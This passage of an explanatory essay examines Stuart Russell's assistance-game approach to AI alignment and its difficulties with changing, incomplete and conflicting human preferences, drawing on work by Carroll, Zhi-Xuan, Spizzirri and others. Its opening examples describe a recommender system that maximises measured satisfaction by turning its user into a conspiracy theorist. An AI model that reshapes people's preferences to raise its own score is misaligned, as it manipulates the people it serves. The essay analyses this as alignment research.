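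In their main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or leave them out. He starts with no wish to see them. At each step he values leaving them out at 10 and seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and not seeing any at −100. If the system ever leaves them out, he goes back to his original preferences. Suppose the system scores each step by what he wants at that step:

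| Number of steps | Total if it always leaves them out | Total if it always shows them | The second plan, judged by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

From three steps onwards, the system does best by converting him. It has perfect information about his preferences and satisfies them nearly all the time.

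One reply is that the user has acquired false beliefs but that his fundamental wants have not changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in belief should ideally count separately, but they expect it to be very difficult to separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, which present methods for learning reward functions mix together. Designers would still have to decide that the machine should judge outcomes by what the user would want if he had true beliefs.

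Scoring each step by some other version of the person creates other problems. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would then be unhappy and wish that he weren't. Carroll and colleagues worked out what a machine would do in both cases under several rules:

| What the machine maximises | Conspiracy theories | Derek |
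|---|---|---|
| satisfaction at each step, by the person's preferences at that step | shows them | leaves him alone |
| satisfaction over the whole period, by the person's final preferences | shows them | encourages him until the last step |
| satisfaction over the whole period, by the person's initial preferences | leaves them out | encourages him |
| satisfaction at each step, by the preferences the person would have had without the machine | leaves them out | encourages him |
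| satisfaction at each step, as long as preferences develop as they would have without the machine | leaves them out | leaves him alone |

The rule about initial preferences, which is closest to the original assistance game, also tends to keep people as they are. If the user started as a conspiracy theorist, the machine would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to doubt. The last rule does well in both examples, but it forbids a machine to help people change for the better, which is the purpose of a therapist or a teacher.

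Carroll and colleagues considered three more rules. The first has the machine look only one step ahead, but it will still serve clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. The second has the machine follow one privileged set of preferences, which works if its designers pick the right set, but picking it was the original problem. The third allows a plan only if every version of the person that the machine could bring about would like it at least as much as doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, the only option this rule allows is doing nothing.

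They also give an example that suggests no rule of this kind can be right everywhere. Diana is tired, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but once she has more energy she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy example, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave its user alone.

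Armstrong and Mindermann showed that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function. A different problem arises when a machine's actions can change that reward function. Even complete information about every reward function the person could have, and how each action would change it, doesn't determine what the machine should do, so better inference would not help.

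Russell's definition could help because it covers whole futures, but it does not settle which Harriet should choose between them. If Harriet watched a film of her life and saw herself turn into a conspiracy theorist, she could rank that life low. But she might rank the same lives differently in ten years. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward function that takes the whole history into account, once they have chosen a rule for dealing with changing preferences.

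### Learning which changes people accept

Russell thinks any useful machine will affect people's preferences, so machines can't just leave them alone. He suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their preferences change. These should concern the process of change, not its result. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she might also think that travelling, arguing with thoughtful people or spending time alone would improve her preferences, without knowing in which direction they would change. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, and admits that some people will strongly disagree with the label.

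Russell applies the same test to nudges, which present choices in ways that steer people towards, for example, saving more for retirement. Each nudge depends on some definition of a better life. He would prefer aids that point out a decision's long-term consequences and leave the person to judge them. He is even warier of using machines to make whole populations kinder or less envious, although he calls the idea tempting.

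Meta-preferences do distinguish some of the difficult cases. The user in the conspiracy example would probably reject the way the system converted him, while Diana may have signed up with her trainer because she wanted someone to push her. But Robbie has to infer meta-preferences from what people say and do, and the influence being judged may already have changed them. A convert may sincerely say that watching those videos was how he learned to think for himself. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that meta-preferences are values too, so people will disagree about them, and settling that disagreement would require another level of preferences.

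Because of the regress, meta-preferences can't provide a neutral foundation, but a machine may not need one. People who disagree about politics mostly agree that debate is a better way to change someone's vote than hypnosis. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people with no theory of how to help a friend whose wishes are changing often do so in ways that most of us find acceptable. Russell's proposal could therefore work for many ordinary influences, but it is least useful when a machine is persuasive enough to change people's views about persuasion.

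### Values with no common scale

Even a person whose preferences never changed might not have complete ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue against using utility or reward functions to represent human values. Such a function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or one is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some values have no common scale, so a person may have no preference between two outcomes without regarding them as equal. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or courage, and that a number keeps none of that content.

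Suppose Harriet is choosing between teaching and music. If she goes by usefulness, teaching scores 60 and music 40, and if she goes by creativity, the scores are reversed. She cares about both qualities and has no way to trade one off against the other. Now the school offers a pay rise that adds 1 point to teaching on either measure. She prefers the better-paid teaching job to the old one, but she still has no preference between it and music. No single set of scores fits these preferences, because if teaching and music had been equal before the pay rise, the extra point would have made her prefer teaching.

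Spizzirri argues that Robbie's uncertainty can't cover such cases, because an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has but not about whether she has one.

Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet has a single utility function and thinks it equally likely that she really cares about usefulness or creativity. He then values the better-paid teaching job at 51 on average and music at 50. Finding out which she cares about would raise the expected value of his choice to 60.5, so he asks. Harriet has no answer, but he presses her, and she picks music more or less at random. Robbie wrongly concludes that she cares about creativity, and he may not bother to ask next time.

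Designers could add the missing hypothesis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to represent incomplete preferences, such as scoring each outcome separately on each value. Robbie would then judge teaching better only if it scored higher on every value. Spizzirri replies that a machine still has to act. When the scores disagree, it must use some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which would be impractical for a machine that makes many decisions.

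Asking is less of a defeat for Russell's programme than Spizzirri suggests, because Russell intends machines to leave important choices to people. If Harriet has no preference between two careers, Robbie could know everything about her and still have no grounds for choosing on her behalf. The mathematics of the assistance game does not include a rule that such choices belong to her, so designers would have to add one. Robbie's reason for leaving the choice to her would not weaken as it learned more, unlike its reason for deferring in the off-switch game.

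Spizzirri's argument also depends on Isaiah Berlin's disputed claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Someone who rejects that claim can say that Harriet just hasn't finished thinking. Spizzirri calls Russell's use of uncertainty an improvement on earlier methods, and says that optimising a fixed account of human values is limited in what it can achieve but not useless.

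### More than one person

Russell wants machines to model each person's preferences separately, so the machines also need a way to combine those preferences. He starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a machine acts for a group, the machine and every member have consistent preferences, and the machine is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. He argued separately that an impartial machine should give everyone the same weight.

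The proof assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai worked out what happens when they don't. In Russell's example, Robbie is looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the cinema and expects rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and expects sunshine. Suppose each is 90% confident, and an outing is worth 1 to the child who wanted it and 0 to the other. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0.5 for each child. If Robbie instead promises the cinema in rain and the beach in sunshine, each child calculates an expected value of 0.9, so both prefer the promise. But when it rains, only Alice gets her way. In general, the weight given to each person's preferences has to grow or shrink according to how well their beliefs predicted events. Over a lifetime, people with mistaken beliefs would lose most of their influence, even though they had agreed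 to the arrangement.

Adding utilities also requires a common scale. The scale of Harriet's rewards made no difference when Robbie served only her, but when he serves two people, their relative scales can determine who gets what. Alice might value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000, and she would make the same choices either way. Russell suspects that people's scales do not differ by very large factors, and thinks machines could learn about them from observation and perhaps from neuroscience. He also suggests using time as a common measure, for example by comparing a lollipop with a five-minute wait. But this helps only if we assume that a five-minute wait matters about equally to everyone, and we can't learn that from Alice's choices.

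People also have a reason to mislead a machine that serves several of them. In the paperclip game, Harriet gained by teaching Robbie what she wanted because they shared a payoff. But if Robbie has one lollipop and gives it to whichever child wants it more, both children gain by exaggerating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this objection to satisfying combined preferences in general. They cite 2020 work on this approach by Fickinger and colleagues, who extended the assistance game to several people, called principals.

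Even if people were honest and their preferences could be compared on a common scale, an impartial robot might be hard to sell. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to find her robot, Robbie, on his way out because people in Somalia need his help more than she does. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to his owner, or that society should compensate Harriet for his time, but he doesn't say how much loyalty would be right.

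### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. A narrow system would follow the standards for its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Society would have many systems with different standards, and no single machine would try to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. They still think it is reasonable to learn reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

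Judging an assistant by its role works well in some of the cases where appealing only to preferences fails. A good assistant owes more to the person it works for than to strangers, so Robbie would cook Harriet's dinner. Diana's trainer and the conspiracy system have the same payoffs, but they differ because a trainer's job includes pushing a reluctant client, while a recommender's job doesn't include turning people into conspiracy theorists. People with very different values might also find it easier to agree on what a trainer should do than on how to rank possible futures.

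Agreed standards work less well for a general assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget this and order her a burger. People disagree about what a good assistant would do, and the answer probably depends on how much she still cares about her health, so the assistant still faces the difficulties of inferring her preferences. Russell's loophole principle is also a problem for agreed standards if the machine is very capable and has a goal that conflicts with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and don't claim decisive arguments for any of its theses.

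### Is a rough ranking enough?

Russell's simplest reply is that people do at least prefer some futures to others. Almost everyone would rather avoid near-term human extinction, or life in a battery farm for humans like the one in *The Matrix*. He admits that things become "much murkier" once we ask in detail how people would like their lives to go.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people have no preferences for a machine to learn. Harriet can't choose between teaching and music, but she prefers either to being dead. That holds under both her ways of scoring careers, and for both her remembering self and her experiencing self. A machine that had learned only this preference would have a good reason not to kill her.

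But the machine has to rely on the preferences people have without its influence. A machine that could change people enough might make someone welcome the battery farm, and then not every version of that person would reject it.

A rough ranking also gives a machine little guidance beyond ruling out disasters. The conspiracy example involves no catastrophe, so the ranking would allow the system either to convert its user or to leave him alone. If the system needed approval from every version of him, it could only do nothing. Most of what a helpful machine might do for people would meet the first standard but not the second. To choose among those actions, Russell's machines would need either the more detailed preferences that he admits are murky or an agreement about which choices to leave to people.
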